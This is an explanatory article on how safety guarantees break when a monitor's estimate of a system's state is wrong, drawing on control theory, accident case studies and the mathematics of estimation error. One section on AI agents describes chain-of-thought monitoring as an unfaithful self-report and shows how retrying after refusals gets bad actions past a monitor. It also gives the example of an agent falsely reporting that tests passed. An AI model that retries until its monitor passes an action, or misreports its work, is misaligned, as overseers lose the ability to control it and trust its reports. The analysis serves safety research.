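# When safety guarantees fail because the monitor's view of the system is wrong

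## How a safety guarantee depends on what the monitor sees

In engineering, a safety guarantee is an argument, often a mathematical proof, that a machine will stay out of certain dangerous conditions. Engineers derive these guarantees for aircraft, robots and cars from control theory, the mathematics of steering systems over time. Some researchers would like similar guarantees for AI models that act on their own. Many of these arguments rely on a *monitor*, which is any person, program or model that watches a system and can stop or correct it. The monitor gets its information about the system from sensors, logs or reports. If that information is wrong, the machine can crash even when the proof contains no mistakes.

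### A car that must stop before a wall

Suppose a car is driving towards a wall, and something on board has to make sure it stops in time. Predicting whether it will stop requires knowing its speed and its distance from the wall, but not the route it took or how long ago it accelerated. These two quantities make up the car's *state*, written x. In *State-space Models*, a set of MIT lecture notes, Frazzoli (2011) defines the state as the information that, together with the inputs from now on, is enough to predict the system's output uniquely. For the car, the inputs are the accelerator and brake commands.

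A program on the car estimates its state from indirect sensor readings, such as a wheel sensor's count of rotations or a radar's timing of an echo. The readings are the *measurement*, y, the result is the *state estimate*, x̂, and the difference x − x̂ between the true state and the estimate is the *estimation error*. If the wall is 38 metres ahead and the program puts it at 40, the error is two metres, and the car has less room to stop than the estimate indicates. The program is usually an *observer*, which runs a model of the car forward, predicts the sensor readings, compares them with the actual readings and adjusts the estimate to reduce the difference.

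*State feedback* is control that uses the true state, while *output feedback* uses only measurements and an estimate made from them. Real machines use output feedback, but much of the theory assumes state feedback. In *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions*, van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues (2026) point out that most work on one popular family of safety proofs assumes the true state is known, although no real application has it perfectly. In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial on ten years of research, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) write a separate equation for the sensors but then concentrate on state feedback. This is a sensible way to develop a theory, since it takes one difficulty at a time, but anyone who wants to apply a safety theorem should first ask how the real system will obtain the state x.

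### Safe now and safe later

A definition of safety has to rule out states from which a crash is already unavoidable, as well as the crash itself. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything yet but which no driver or computer can save. The *safe set* therefore contains only states from which the car can still stop in time, so its extent depends on the brakes as well as on where the wall is.

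Engineers usually describe the safe set with a function h that is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside. For the car, h(x) could be the gap that would remain if the car braked as hard as possible from this moment. Never leaving the set then means:

if h(x(0)) ≥ 0, then h(x(t)) ≥ 0 at every later time t.

A common way to ensure this is to limit how fast h may fall as it nears zero. A function h that allows such a limit is called a *control barrier function*.

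A *safety filter* enforces the condition while the machine runs. It sits between whoever chooses the actions and the hardware that carries them out. If the proposed action would keep the system in the safe set, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, it substitutes the closest action that would. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system of this general type, the automatic ground-collision system on the F-16 fighter. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

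The system did not need the pilot to be competent, or even conscious. This independence is much of the appeal of filters for machine learning. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) call it separation in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*. The safety argument is about the filter, so engineers can retrain or replace the component that proposes actions without redoing the argument. They no longer have to trust that component, but they have to trust other parts of the system instead, and much of that trust is in the state estimate.

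### The guarantee is an "if ... then"

The car is guaranteed to stay in the safe set if the model of the car and the state estimate are right and the brakes carry out the commands. Methods that allow for errors give the same kind of conditional guarantee, except that the model and the estimate may be wrong by up to a stated amount.

Wan and colleagues state this precisely, using three conditions. A certificate worked out at design time must establish that the fallback manoeuvre is safe, the set of actions the filter approves must contain none that is unsafe in the true state, and every command must pass through the filter before it reaches the hardware. They prove that the chance of any violation during a run is at most the chance that the certificate fails plus the sum, over all steps, of the chance that the approved set contains an unsafe action. The third condition is assumed to hold always,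 so it adds no term to the bound. If the risk per step is one in a million and the run has a thousand steps, the steps contribute at most one in a thousand. They also show that when the filter computes its approvals from the state estimate in a fixed way, with no randomness or statistical testing of its own, all of the statistical risk in those steps comes from the state estimation.

A safety guarantee also depends on how recent the monitor's state estimate is. If a vehicle is moving at 20 metres a second, a position estimate that was exact half a second ago is now ten metres off. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and vehicles, lists up-to-date state estimates with justified uncertainty bounds among the things a safety filter needs besides correct optimisation.

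A proof is still valid when one of its premises is false, because it only shows what follows from the premises. But it no longer gives a reason to believe the conclusion, even though the conclusion may still be true and the car may stop in time.

Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, demonstrate this in a racing simulator. They put a learned driving policy behind a safety filter and tested two settings: a cautious one, which let the car use up at most 8 per cent of its remaining clearance in one step, and a permissive one, which allowed up to 55 per cent. Under both settings, the filter used a model with a tyre friction coefficient of 1.05. When the simulated track had that friction, the car never crashed in 60 laps under either setting, as the theory requires, whereas without a filter it crashed in 45. They then lowered the track's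 friction to 0.6 without changing the filter's model. The car crashed in 10 of 60 laps under the permissive setting but finished all 60 under the cautious one.

On the slippery track, the theorem covered neither setting. The cautious setting succeeded because it kept a wide margin, which slowed the car by about a second a lap on the normal track, but nobody had proved that the margin would be wide enough. The permissive filter still helped without its guarantee, since the unfiltered car crashed on every slippery lap. These are preliminary results from one simulator with one altered parameter, and the crash rates should not be applied to other machines. The filter computed corrections on the slippery track just as it had on the normal one. Borquez and Fisac point out that, more generally, a deployed system usually cannot detect when its filter's assumptions have stopped holding.

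### Three ways for the estimate to be wrong

On the slippery track, either the filter's model or its state estimate could be called wrong. The designers had written friction into the model as a fixed number, but friction helps determine what the car does next, so it could also be treated as part of the state. The choice is partly a matter of convenience. It matters more how the filter came to have the wrong friction value and whether anything on board could have corrected it.

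**The measurement is inaccurate.** The radar overstates the distance to the wall by two metres. This is the easiest case to handle, because if someone can justify a limit on the size of the error (an *error bound*), the filter can treat the wall as that much nearer. Van Wijk and colleagues, for example, assume that noise never exceeds a known level and that the estimator's error stays within a known bound.

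**No sensor measures the relevant fact.** Suppose there is ice in front of the wall, and the car has a radar and a wheel sensor. Dry and icy roads produce the same readings until the driver brakes, and a more precise radar would not change that. Control theorists call a system *observable* if its state can be worked out from the record of measurements and inputs. They use the term *partial observability* when different states can produce the same measurements. Wan and colleagues prove that if two states look alike but require different decisions, any filter must give up some reliability or some usefulness. van Wijk and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the system is observable.

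**The measurement is the system's own report, and the report is false.** Here the monitor has no radar and relies on a message from the driving software that the road is clear for 60 metres. Chow, Richmond and colleagues explain in *Certified Control* why something close to this design is standard in self-driving cars. Interpreting sensor data is harder than steering, and it takes large neural networks that nobody knows how to verify. A monitor small enough to verify cannot reliably tell snowflakes from a motorcycle, so it will either brake for snow or miss the motorcycle. Designers therefore tend to make the monitor use the perception of the system it is supposed to check.

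A *self-report* can be false without any intent to deceive. A network that fails to detect a motorcycle will steer towards it and also report a clear road. Because the same error causes both the false report and the danger, a self-report's accuracy in ordinary driving may be very weak evidence of its accuracy in an emergency. A radar's past accuracy is a fair guide to its accuracy in an emergency because its noise is unrelated to the car's plans.

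Chow and colleagues require the driving software to give the monitor laser readings that show unbroken lines of sight down the lane. The sensor unit signs the readings cryptographically, and the monitor checks only that they are genuine and cover the lane densely enough. The researchers built this system into a one-tenth-scale car and used confetti to simulate snow. The monitor still depends on the sensors, but no longer on the software that interprets their readings.

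### An AI agent and its monitor

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. An *agent* is a language model connected to tools. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes agents that browse the internet, write and run code, and work with other agents. An agent's inputs are its instructions and whatever its tools return. By Frazzoli's definition, its state consists of the model's learned parameters, the text the model is currently working from, and the condition of the files and computers the agent can access.

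Unlike the car's state, much of the agent's state is available to its developer as exact numbers. But nobody can reliably work out from billions of numbers what an overseer wants to know, such as whether the agent is about to delete a test that its code keeps failing. So the overseer relies on an estimate, often just a judgment that the agent is doing what the user asked, and forms it mainly from two records.

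The *action log* lists the commands the agent issued and their results. If separate software writes the log, it resembles an ordinary sensor in that it is accurate about what it covers but omits the rest, including the purpose of a command. The *chain of thought* is the reasoning text the model writes before it answers or acts. It can reveal a purpose before any harm is done, but it is a self-report. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, recommends reading it for signs of intended misbehaviour and acknowledges that some misbehaviour will go undetected. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors with access to the chain of thought do better than monitors that see only actions. The text evidently carries information, but being useful to a monitor does not make it faithful to the process that produced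 the behaviour.

The monitor may be a person, but agents produce far more text than people can read. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that a second language model now commonly reviews the agent's actions, its chain of thought or both, to block harmful actions before they take effect. This second model fills the role of a safety filter but lacks the mathematics behind one. Nobody has written down a function h for "does what the user wants", and nobody has a model that predicts an agent the way a braking formula predicts a car. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) nevertheless proposes using safety filters in conversation. In its example, an assistant changes its reply in advance to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

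Agents can also retry after a refusal, so even a modest error rate in the monitor can make it likely that a bad action gets through. Wan and colleagues consider a gate that wrongly passes 5 per cent of bad actions. If the gate's errors are independent and the agent keeps proposing bad actions until one passes, the chance that one gets through is 40 per cent within ten attempts and 92 per cent within fifty. This can happen without ill intent if the agent habitually retries after a refusal.

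Developers also use human judgment earlier, to shape the model itself. In *training on human feedback*, people rate or compare a model's answers, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. The rater is also a monitor working from an estimate. Suppose an agent reports that all tests passed when it never ran them, and the rater believes it. The resulting high rating makes false reports more likely in the future, whereas a bad radar reading spoils only one stop.

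Developers of AI agents rely heavily on the assumption that the monitor's view is right, but this assumption so far has no error bound. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls monitorability a core pillar of the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. It acknowledges that the company has so far relied partly on chain of thought to achieve monitorability, and concludes that models will become harder to monitor this way as they grow more capable. Taylor and colleagues test new models before release for the properties that monitoring depends on, and found that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

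## Accidents caused by safety systems acting on false readings

Accident investigators in other fields have documented in detail what can happen when a monitor's view of a machine is wrong. In each accident below, an automatic system or a trained operator took an action that would have been reasonable if a false reading had been correct. Each accident had several causes, but this section focuses on the false reading because it determined what the safety function did.

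### The Schiaparelli Mars lander, 2016

On 19 October 2016, the European Space Agency's test lander Schiaparelli hit the surface of Mars at about 150 metres a second, after its software had switched off its thrusters at an altitude of 3.7 kilometres. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) gives the inquiry board's account of the descent.

The lander had to track its attitude (which way it was pointing) and its altitude. It calculated its attitude by adding up the rotation rates from a motion sensor, starting from an orientation that a sun sensor had supplied before entry. Nothing corrected this sum later in the descent, so any error in it remained.

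The parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, and the lander swung beneath it faster than the motion sensor could measure. The sensor correctly set a flag to show that it had reached its limit, a condition called saturation. While the flag was set, the software kept adding the maximum measurable rate, as though the lander were turning steadily in one direction, when it was actually swinging back and forth. This left the estimate of the lander's orientation wrong by about 165 degrees. Soon afterwards, the lander was hanging almost straight down from its parachute, but the software's estimate had it nearly upside down.

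The engineers had expected the flag to last 15 milliseconds. At 150 degrees a second, which preflight simulations had shown was possible, that would add only about two degrees of false rotation. Adding 165 degrees at that rate would take just over a second. Nobody had measured the flag's duration when the supplier delivered the sensor.

The radar then came on and measured the distance to the ground correctly. To turn a distance along the radar beam into a height, the software used the attitude estimate:

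altitude = range × cos(angle from the vertical).

When the lander hangs straight, the angle is close to zero and its cosine is close to one. At 165 degrees the cosine is about −0.97, so a range of 3.7 kilometres along the lander's axis becomes an altitude of roughly 3.6 kilometres below the ground.

The software checked the radar's figures against those from the motion sensor, and the two disagreed for more than five seconds. But the designers had planned only for a faulty radar, and they knew that the lander could not land without radar data. So when the check's time limit ran out, the software accepted the radar data and went on combining a correct range with a wrong angle. It had no test for whether the resulting altitude was physically possible.

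The negative computed altitude was below the limit for releasing the parachute, so the lander released it. The thrusters started two seconds later. The software was designed to shut them off when the lander's estimated energy, a combination of height and speed, fell below a threshold, and the large negative height put the estimate far below it. The thrusters were meant to fire for 30 seconds, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, but they stopped after three, as soon as the software allowed. The lander then switched on the equipment meant for use on the ground and fell for 34 seconds.

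The board recommended simple tests, such as checking that the altitude is not negative and has not changed from 3.7 kilometres to a negative value within a second. The radar echoes were also evidence against the attitude estimate, since a lander pointing its radar at the sky would not have received any. The board thought a safe landing might still have been possible after the saturation if the software had used the radar to work out the attitude again.

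Tolker-Nielsen also points out that if the flag had lasted only 15 milliseconds, the landing would probably have succeeded, and nobody would have found the other weaknesses. Engineers would then have had a successful flight as evidence for a design that could not recover from an error in its attitude estimate.

### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

A wing that meets the oncoming air at too steep an angle loses much of its lift, which pilots call a stall. Vanes on the left and right of an airliner's nose measure this angle, called the *angle of attack*. Boeing gave the 737 MAX an automatic system called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the angle was high. It acted on the reading from a single vane.

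On Lion Air flight 610, which left Jakarta on 29 October 2018, the angle-of-attack vane was misaligned and gave too high a reading. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down although the aircraft was not near a stall, and the crew eventually lost control. All 189 people on board died. Bellamy (2019) reports that the Indonesian investigators, the KNKT, made 89 findings and blamed a combination of the sensor, the design of MCAS, weak oversight of its certification, and gaps in pilot training and reporting.

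Mechanics had recently fitted the faulty sensor to this aircraft, which then behaved similarly on the flight before the accident. According to KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), the defect log entry for that flight left out part of what had happened. Maintenance staff worked from this entry, and nobody corrected the fault.

Boeing had counted on the pilots as a second line of defence. Following official guidance, it assumed that they would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds, and it rated the hazard from a malfunction partly on that basis. The Lion Air pilots took longer. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the KNKT's conclusion that the crew did not understand what the aircraft was doing or know how to resolve it. The safety argument assumed both an accurate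 vane and a timely response from the pilots, and both assumptions were false on this flight.

In the second crash, on 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 went down shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Flightradar24 explains that MCAS was again acting on one sensor, this time a damaged one. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that something, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane, and objected that the Ethiopian report omitted its evidence for this. MCAS lowered the nose in both crashes, although the vane was misaligned in the first and missing in the second.

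### The Cruise robotaxi, 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its response, and the engineering firm Exponent examined the technical causes.

Exponent found that the car had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other vehicle up to the impact, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). After hitting her, the car lost track of her. Carrier Management (2024) explains that most of her body was now out of view of the lidar, the sensor that locates objects with laser light. A side camera still showed her feet and lower legs until the car finally stopped. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi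 struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* describes how the software briefly detected the legs but never classified them as a person or tracked them. Exponent found nothing wrong with the sensors.

The software classified the frontal impact as a side collision. The car was programmed to pull over out of traffic after a side collision, so it drove forward with the woman underneath, for about 20 feet (six metres) according to Cruise. The software also had the car's position wrong. The car was already in the lane next to the kerb, so it would have had little reason to move even after a side collision.

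Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and GM, which is a reason for caution mainly about the firm's account of how Cruise dealt with officials. There is less reason to doubt the misclassification, because Cruise had little to gain by inventing a fault in its own product and admitting to it.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless licence on 24 October. According to Luu's summary of the Quinn Emanuel report, the department complained that Cruise had not disclosed the car's movement after the impact and had played a video that left out the dragging. If that is right, the regulator had the same problem as the car. It was a monitor that could stop the system, but it relied on the company it supervised to tell it what had happened.

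### Three Mile Island, 1979

A misleading light in the control room contributed to the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the plant's steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure in the cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to release it. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the valve should have closed once the pressure had fallen, but it stuck open. The instruments indicated that it had closed, so the staff did not know that cooling water was escaping as steam.

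According to BTW Media, the light showed only that the control system had sent the electrical command to close the valve. It was not connected to anything that sensed the valve's position. In the terms used for the car, a measurement y depends on the state x. The light depended on the input, so it was a self-report rather than a measurement.

The light matched the valve's position whenever the valve responded to commands, so each normal closing made the light look reliable. The light could be wrong only when the valve failed to respond, which was the event the operators needed to know about. The plant had installed the light after the same valve stuck open during start-up testing.

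Another instrument showed a high water level in the pressuriser, the tank below the valve, and the operators took this to mean that the whole cooling system had plenty of water. So they cut back the emergency cooling while the reactor was losing water, and part of the core melted. The leak lasted about two hours and 22 minutes, until they closed a second valve further along the pipe. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* describes the accident as the most serious at a US commercial nuclear plant, although the small releases of radioactivity had no detectable effect on health.

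The operators did have evidence of the leak. The drain pipe was hotter than normal, radiation in the containment building was rising, water was collecting in its sump and the coolant pressure was falling. But each of these signs needed interpreting, while the light seemed to show directly whether the valve was closed. The misleading light was also far from the only problem. NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), sent out eight days after the accident, lists six possible human, design and mechanical failures, including that both back-up water supplies to the steam generators were shut off when the accident began.

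### Driverless and assisted cars in 2026

More recent failures of this kind have mostly done less damage. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), a notice that the robotaxi company Zoox filed with the US road-safety regulator, identifies the defect as software that may not detect and respond to heavy smoke. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox car drove into smoke hiding a fire scene that nobody had yet marked off with cones, then braked hard while trying to steer away. A remote worker guided it back out, and nobody was hurt. Zoox found no other event like it and updated the software on all 105 affected vehicles.

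Waymo's recall a few weeks earlier is harder to classify. Its cars had entered closed freeway lanes, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo updated the software in June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eleven further closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. Waymo then took its cars off freeways until it had a better fix.

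Tesla's driver-assistance system relies entirely on cameras, and a separate function is meant to warn the driver when glare or something in the air degrades their view. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that the investigators reviewed, this function failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla concluded that an updated version might have made a difference in three of the nine. The investigation is still open, and NHTSA has not decided whether there is a defect.

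A false reading can also come from a person. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", so the car drove past the bus. There was no crash. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives only preliminary findings, without a probable cause.

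### What would have exposed each error

A single line of code could have rejected Schiaparelli's negative altitude without extra hardware. But a plausibility check like this catches only impossible values. If the attitude estimate had been wrong by 40 degrees instead of 165, the computed altitude would have been about a quarter too low but still positive, so it would have passed the check.

A misaligned vane on an airliner can likewise produce a plausible reading, so the natural check is to compare it with another sensor. Aviation Safety Network gives separate recordings for the left and right vanes on the Ethiopian flight, so a second reading existed, but MCAS did not use it. A disagreement between two sensors does not show which one is wrong, and the theory of redundant sensors covers how many are needed to tell. But MCAS could have been disabled when the vanes disagreed, without identifying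 the faulty one, because pilots can fly the aircraft with MCAS off. Schiaparelli had no equivalent option because it needed an altitude to land.

Another sensor probably would not have helped the Cruise car, whose camera already had the woman's legs in view. The car misclassified a frontal collision as a side collision, and the designers could not have allowed for that with a wider margin, as they could for an error measured in metres or degrees. They could have made the car choose an action that was acceptable under either classification. Staying where it was would have blocked a lane after a side collision, but it would not have dragged anyone after a frontal one.

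At Three Mile Island, the indicator light showed the command sent to the valve, so after the command to close, its signal was the same whether the valve was open or shut. Better processing of that signal could not have revealed the valve's position. The operators needed a sensor on the valve itself, or enough distrust of the light to act on the other readings.

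## How an estimation error breaks a proved guarantee

Schiaparelli's software switched off the thrusters because it applied a sensible rule to a wrong altitude estimate. A safety filter can fail in the same way. For a simple vehicle, a few lines of algebra show how far the estimation error takes the vehicle past its limit.

### The barrier condition and the basic filter

Suppose the state of a machine changes over time according to

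rate of change of x = f(x) + g(x)u.

Here u is the input, f(x) describes how the state would change with no input, and g(x) describes how strongly the input acts on each part of the state. The function h, which is negative only outside the safe set, is a control barrier function if, at every state in the set, the machine has some available input that satisfies

∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

The gradient ∇h(x) lists how much h changes for a small change in each part of the state. Multiplying it by the rate of change of the state gives the left side, which is how fast the safety margin h would grow or shrink under the input u. The right side limits how fast the margin may shrink. The designer chooses α, which must be an increasing function that equals zero when h is zero. The simplest choice multiplies h by a positive constant, also written α below.

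At the edge of the safe set, h is zero, so the right side is zero and h may not fall. Deeper inside, h may fall, but the limit tightens as the system gets closer to the edge. *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) describes this as requiring the system to slow down as it approaches the boundary. With a constant α of 0.5 per second, the system can use up at most 39 per cent of its remaining margin in one second, and it never uses up all of it. Van Wijk and colleagues start from the theorem that any sufficiently smooth controller that satisfies the inequality throughout the safe set keeps the system in that set.

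The safety filter turns this condition into a small optimisation problem, which it solves again at every step:

choose u to minimise ‖u − u_p‖², subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)) and the limits of the actuators.

Here u_p is the proposed action and ‖u − u_p‖ is the size of the change to it. Because the barrier condition is linear in u, this is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve many times a second.

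The state appears in four places in the barrier condition: in ∇h, f, g and h. A real machine has to use the estimate x̂ in all four, so its filter enforces

∇h(x̂)·(f(x̂) + g(x̂)u) ≥ −α(h(x̂)).

The theorem requires the inequality to hold at the true state x. The filter can solve its optimisation problem perfectly and still return an input that violates the inequality at x.

### A vehicle that stops too close to the wall

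Let d be a vehicle's distance from a wall and v the speed at which it approaches. For simplicity, suppose it can change speed instantly, so that v is the input. It must stay at least d_min from the wall, so h = d − d_min, and the barrier condition becomes

v ≤ α(d − d_min).

Now suppose the estimate d̂ is always too large by e. The filter allows

v ≤ α(d̂ − d_min) = α(d − (d_min − e)).

When the distance estimate is too large by e, the filter enforces a minimum distance of d_min − e instead of d_min. If the driving program keeps commanding more speed than the filter allows, the vehicle settles at that shorter distance and violates the required minimum by e. For example, suppose the vehicle must stay three metres from the wall, the estimate is two metres too large and α is 0.5 per second. At a true distance of three metres, the filter still allows a speed of one metre per second, and the vehicle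 ends up one metre from the wall.

The estimated distance never falls below three metres, so the condition would appear satisfied throughout a log of the filter's inputs and outputs. A smaller α would slow the approach without changing where it ends. This kind of caution prevented crashes in Borquez and Fisac's racing simulator, but it only delays the violation when the error in distance is constant.

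Errors that fluctuate around zero do less harm if the vehicle can reverse, because its position then depends on an average of the errors over roughly the last 1/α seconds. If the vehicle can only move forwards, the errors do not cancel, because each overestimate lets it move closer and no underestimate moves it back. It ends up too close by about the largest overestimate that keeps recurring.

Cosner and colleagues simulated a Segway, a two-wheeled balancing vehicle, that had to stop before a line. A constant estimation error placed it 0.4 metres behind its true position. With a filter that did not account for this error, the Segway left the safe set after three seconds. An error in the other direction would have made it stop early, which is safe but leaves some space unused.

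### Braking with a speedometer that reads low

A real car needs distance to stop. If its brakes can slow it at a rate a, a suitable barrier function is

h = d − v²/(2a),

the gap that would remain after full braking. At 20 metres a second, with braking at 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 400/10 = 40 metres.

If the speedometer reads 18 metres a second, the estimated stopping distance is 324/10 = 32.4 metres. A filter that waits until the estimated h reaches zero applies the brakes at that distance from the wall. The square of the car's speed at the wall is then 20² − 2 × 5 × 32.4 = 76, so the car hits the wall at about 8.7 metres a second, or 31 kilometres an hour.

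In general, the impact speed is √(v² − v̂²), where v is the car's true speed and v̂ is the speedometer reading when braking begins. If the reading is 10 per cent low, the car hits the wall at 44 per cent of its original speed. Even a reading 1 per cent low results in an impact at 14 per cent. The impact speed does not depend on the braking rate a, because the filter would brake later if the brakes were stronger.

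If the speedometer reads 10 per cent low throughout braking, the distance to the wall shrinks faster than the estimated stopping distance, so the estimated h turns negative soon after braking begins. Unlike the vehicle that settles too close to the wall, this car can detect that something is wrong, but its brakes are already fully on and it cannot brake any harder.

### How far the true margin can be from the estimated one

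Both examples follow from a general inequality:

h(x) ≥ h(x̂) − L‖x − x̂‖.

Here ‖x − x̂‖ is the size of the estimation error and L is the Lipschitz constant of h, the most that h can change per unit of change in the state. When h = d − d_min, an error of one metre in d changes h by one metre, so L is 1. In the braking example, the stopping distance changes with speed at a rate of v/a, which is 4 metres for each metre per second when the car travels at 20 metres a second. A speed error of 2 metres a second can therefore reduce the true margin by at most 8 metres, and the actual shortfall was 7.6 metres. At 40 metres a second, v/a doubles, so the same speedometer error reduces the margin by about twice as much.

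If engineers have an error bound, they can require h(x̂) to be at least L times that bound, which ensures that h(x) is not negative. Van Wijk and colleagues list this kind of margin as the simple but more conservative option. Without an error bound, a positive h(x̂) implies nothing about h(x).

The inequality shows whether the machine is in the safe set at a given moment, but the filter also has to choose the right input. In *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025) convert the estimation error into an error in the input. Write k(x) for the input the controller would choose if the state were x. When the controller receives the estimate x̂ instead, the machine moves exactly as if the controller had the true state but the actuator added an error of k(x̂) − k(x) to the input. A controller that reacts sharply to small changes in the state can therefore turn a small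 estimation error into a large input error.

The basic filter has little protection against estimation errors. When it intervenes, it makes the smallest change that satisfies the inequality. This usually leaves no slack, so even a small unwanted input in the wrong direction breaks the condition. Nanayakkara and colleagues simulated a wheeled robot in a corridor that extended one unit either side of the centre line, with a target path that went partly outside the corridor. They shifted the estimate so that the robot appeared safer than it was. With the basic filter, errors of at most 0.1 in each part of the state were enough to violate the safety condition.

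### What certainty equivalence proves

In the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control problem, it is best to use the estimate as though it were the true state. The system is linear, so doubling both the state and the input doubles the rate of change, and the noise is Gaussian, meaning it follows a bell curve. The aim is to minimise the average of a quadratic cost, which adds up squared deviations from a target and squared inputs.

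If the true state is available, the best input is u = −Fx, where the designer calculates the gain F from the model and the cost. If only measurements are available, the best input is u = −Fx̂, where x̂ is the estimate from a Kalman filter, an observer that weights its corrections optimally for the assumed noise. Using x̂ as though it were certain is called *certainty equivalence*. Under the *separation principle*, the designer can also work out F without considering the noise and the Kalman filter without considering the cost. The two usually appear together, but *Separated design of encoder and controller for networked linear quadratic optimal control* (2014) notes that a certainty-equivalent controller can be optimal even where separate design is not.

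Georgiou and Lindquist (2011), in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*, go through the standard argument. For a state that is a single number, the part of the cost that the controller can influence is proportional to the average of (u + Fx)². Replace x with x̂ plus the estimation error. Given the measurements, the error averages zero, so the cross term disappears:

average of (u + Fx)² = average of (u + Fx̂)² + F²Σ,

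where Σ is the variance of the estimation error. Choosing u = −Fx̂ makes the first term on the right zero. The second term is the cost of not knowing the state exactly, and no input can reduce it as long as Σ does not depend on the input.

In a linear system with an exact model, Σ does not depend on the input, because the Kalman filter's prediction uses the same command that the actuator applies, so the command cancels out of x − x̂. Georgiou and Lindquist point out that early papers often assumed this independence without proving it. The proof is harder than it looks because it has to show that a nonlinear controller cannot extract extra information from the measurements.

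The theorem is much less useful for safety. A quadratic cost is an average that penalises errors in both directions equally, whereas a safety constraint must hold at all times and restricts errors in only one direction. Suppose the vehicle approaching the wall has a Kalman filter with Gaussian errors, and its controller holds the estimated distance at exactly d_min. The vehicle will be too close half the time, even though no better estimate is available. Adding a margin of three standard deviations of the error would reduce this to about 0.1 per cent of the time, but no finite margin would reduce it to zero, because Gaussian errors have no maximum size.

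### Doyle's counterexample

The separation principle also assumes that the model is exact. By the 1970s, control theorists knew that the optimal state-feedback controller u = −Fx tolerates large modelling errors in continuous time. The system remains stable, meaning that it settles back towards its target after a disturbance, if an actuator is more than half as strong as the designer assumed, however much stronger it is. They did not know whether any such tolerance, or *margin*, is guaranteed when the controller uses a Kalman filter's estimate of the state. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that none is.

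His counterexample has a state with two parts and a sensor that measures only one of them:

rate of change of x₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w
rate of change of x₂ = x₂ + u + w
y = x₁ + n.

Here w is a random disturbance and n is sensor noise. The system is observable, and without control it diverges from its target. The optimal controller is u = −F(x̂₁ + x̂₂), where x̂₁ and x̂₂ are the two parts of the Kalman filter's state estimate. The filter corrects both parts by K times the difference between the actual and predicted measurements. F is larger when the designer gives more weight to staying near the target relative to saving control effort, and K is larger when the disturbance is stronger.

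Now let the actuator deliver m times the commanded input, while the designer assumed m = 1. The blog post *no gain margins lqg* (2017) works through the algebra and shows that the system can be stable only if

K + F − 4 + 2(m − 1)KF > 0 and 1 + (1 − m)KF > 0.

The inequality on the right means m must be less than 1 + 1/(KF). If K and F are both 10,000, an actuator that is one part in a million too strong makes the system unstable. If the controller has the true state and the same F, the system is stable for every m from 0.0004 up.

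Lowering the gains from the extreme value of 10,000 does not solve the problem. In this example, K and F are always greater than 4, so 1/(KF) is always less than 1/16. An actuator 6.25 per cent too strong therefore makes the system unstable, whatever cost weights the designer chooses.

The instability arises because the Kalman filter's prediction uses u while the system receives mu. The command no longer cancels out of the estimation error x − x̂, and a term proportional to (m − 1)u remains. The command now changes the error, the error changes the estimate, and the estimate determines the next command. With large enough gains, this loop amplifies itself. The state of an unstable system can grow without limit and eventually leave any bounded safe set.

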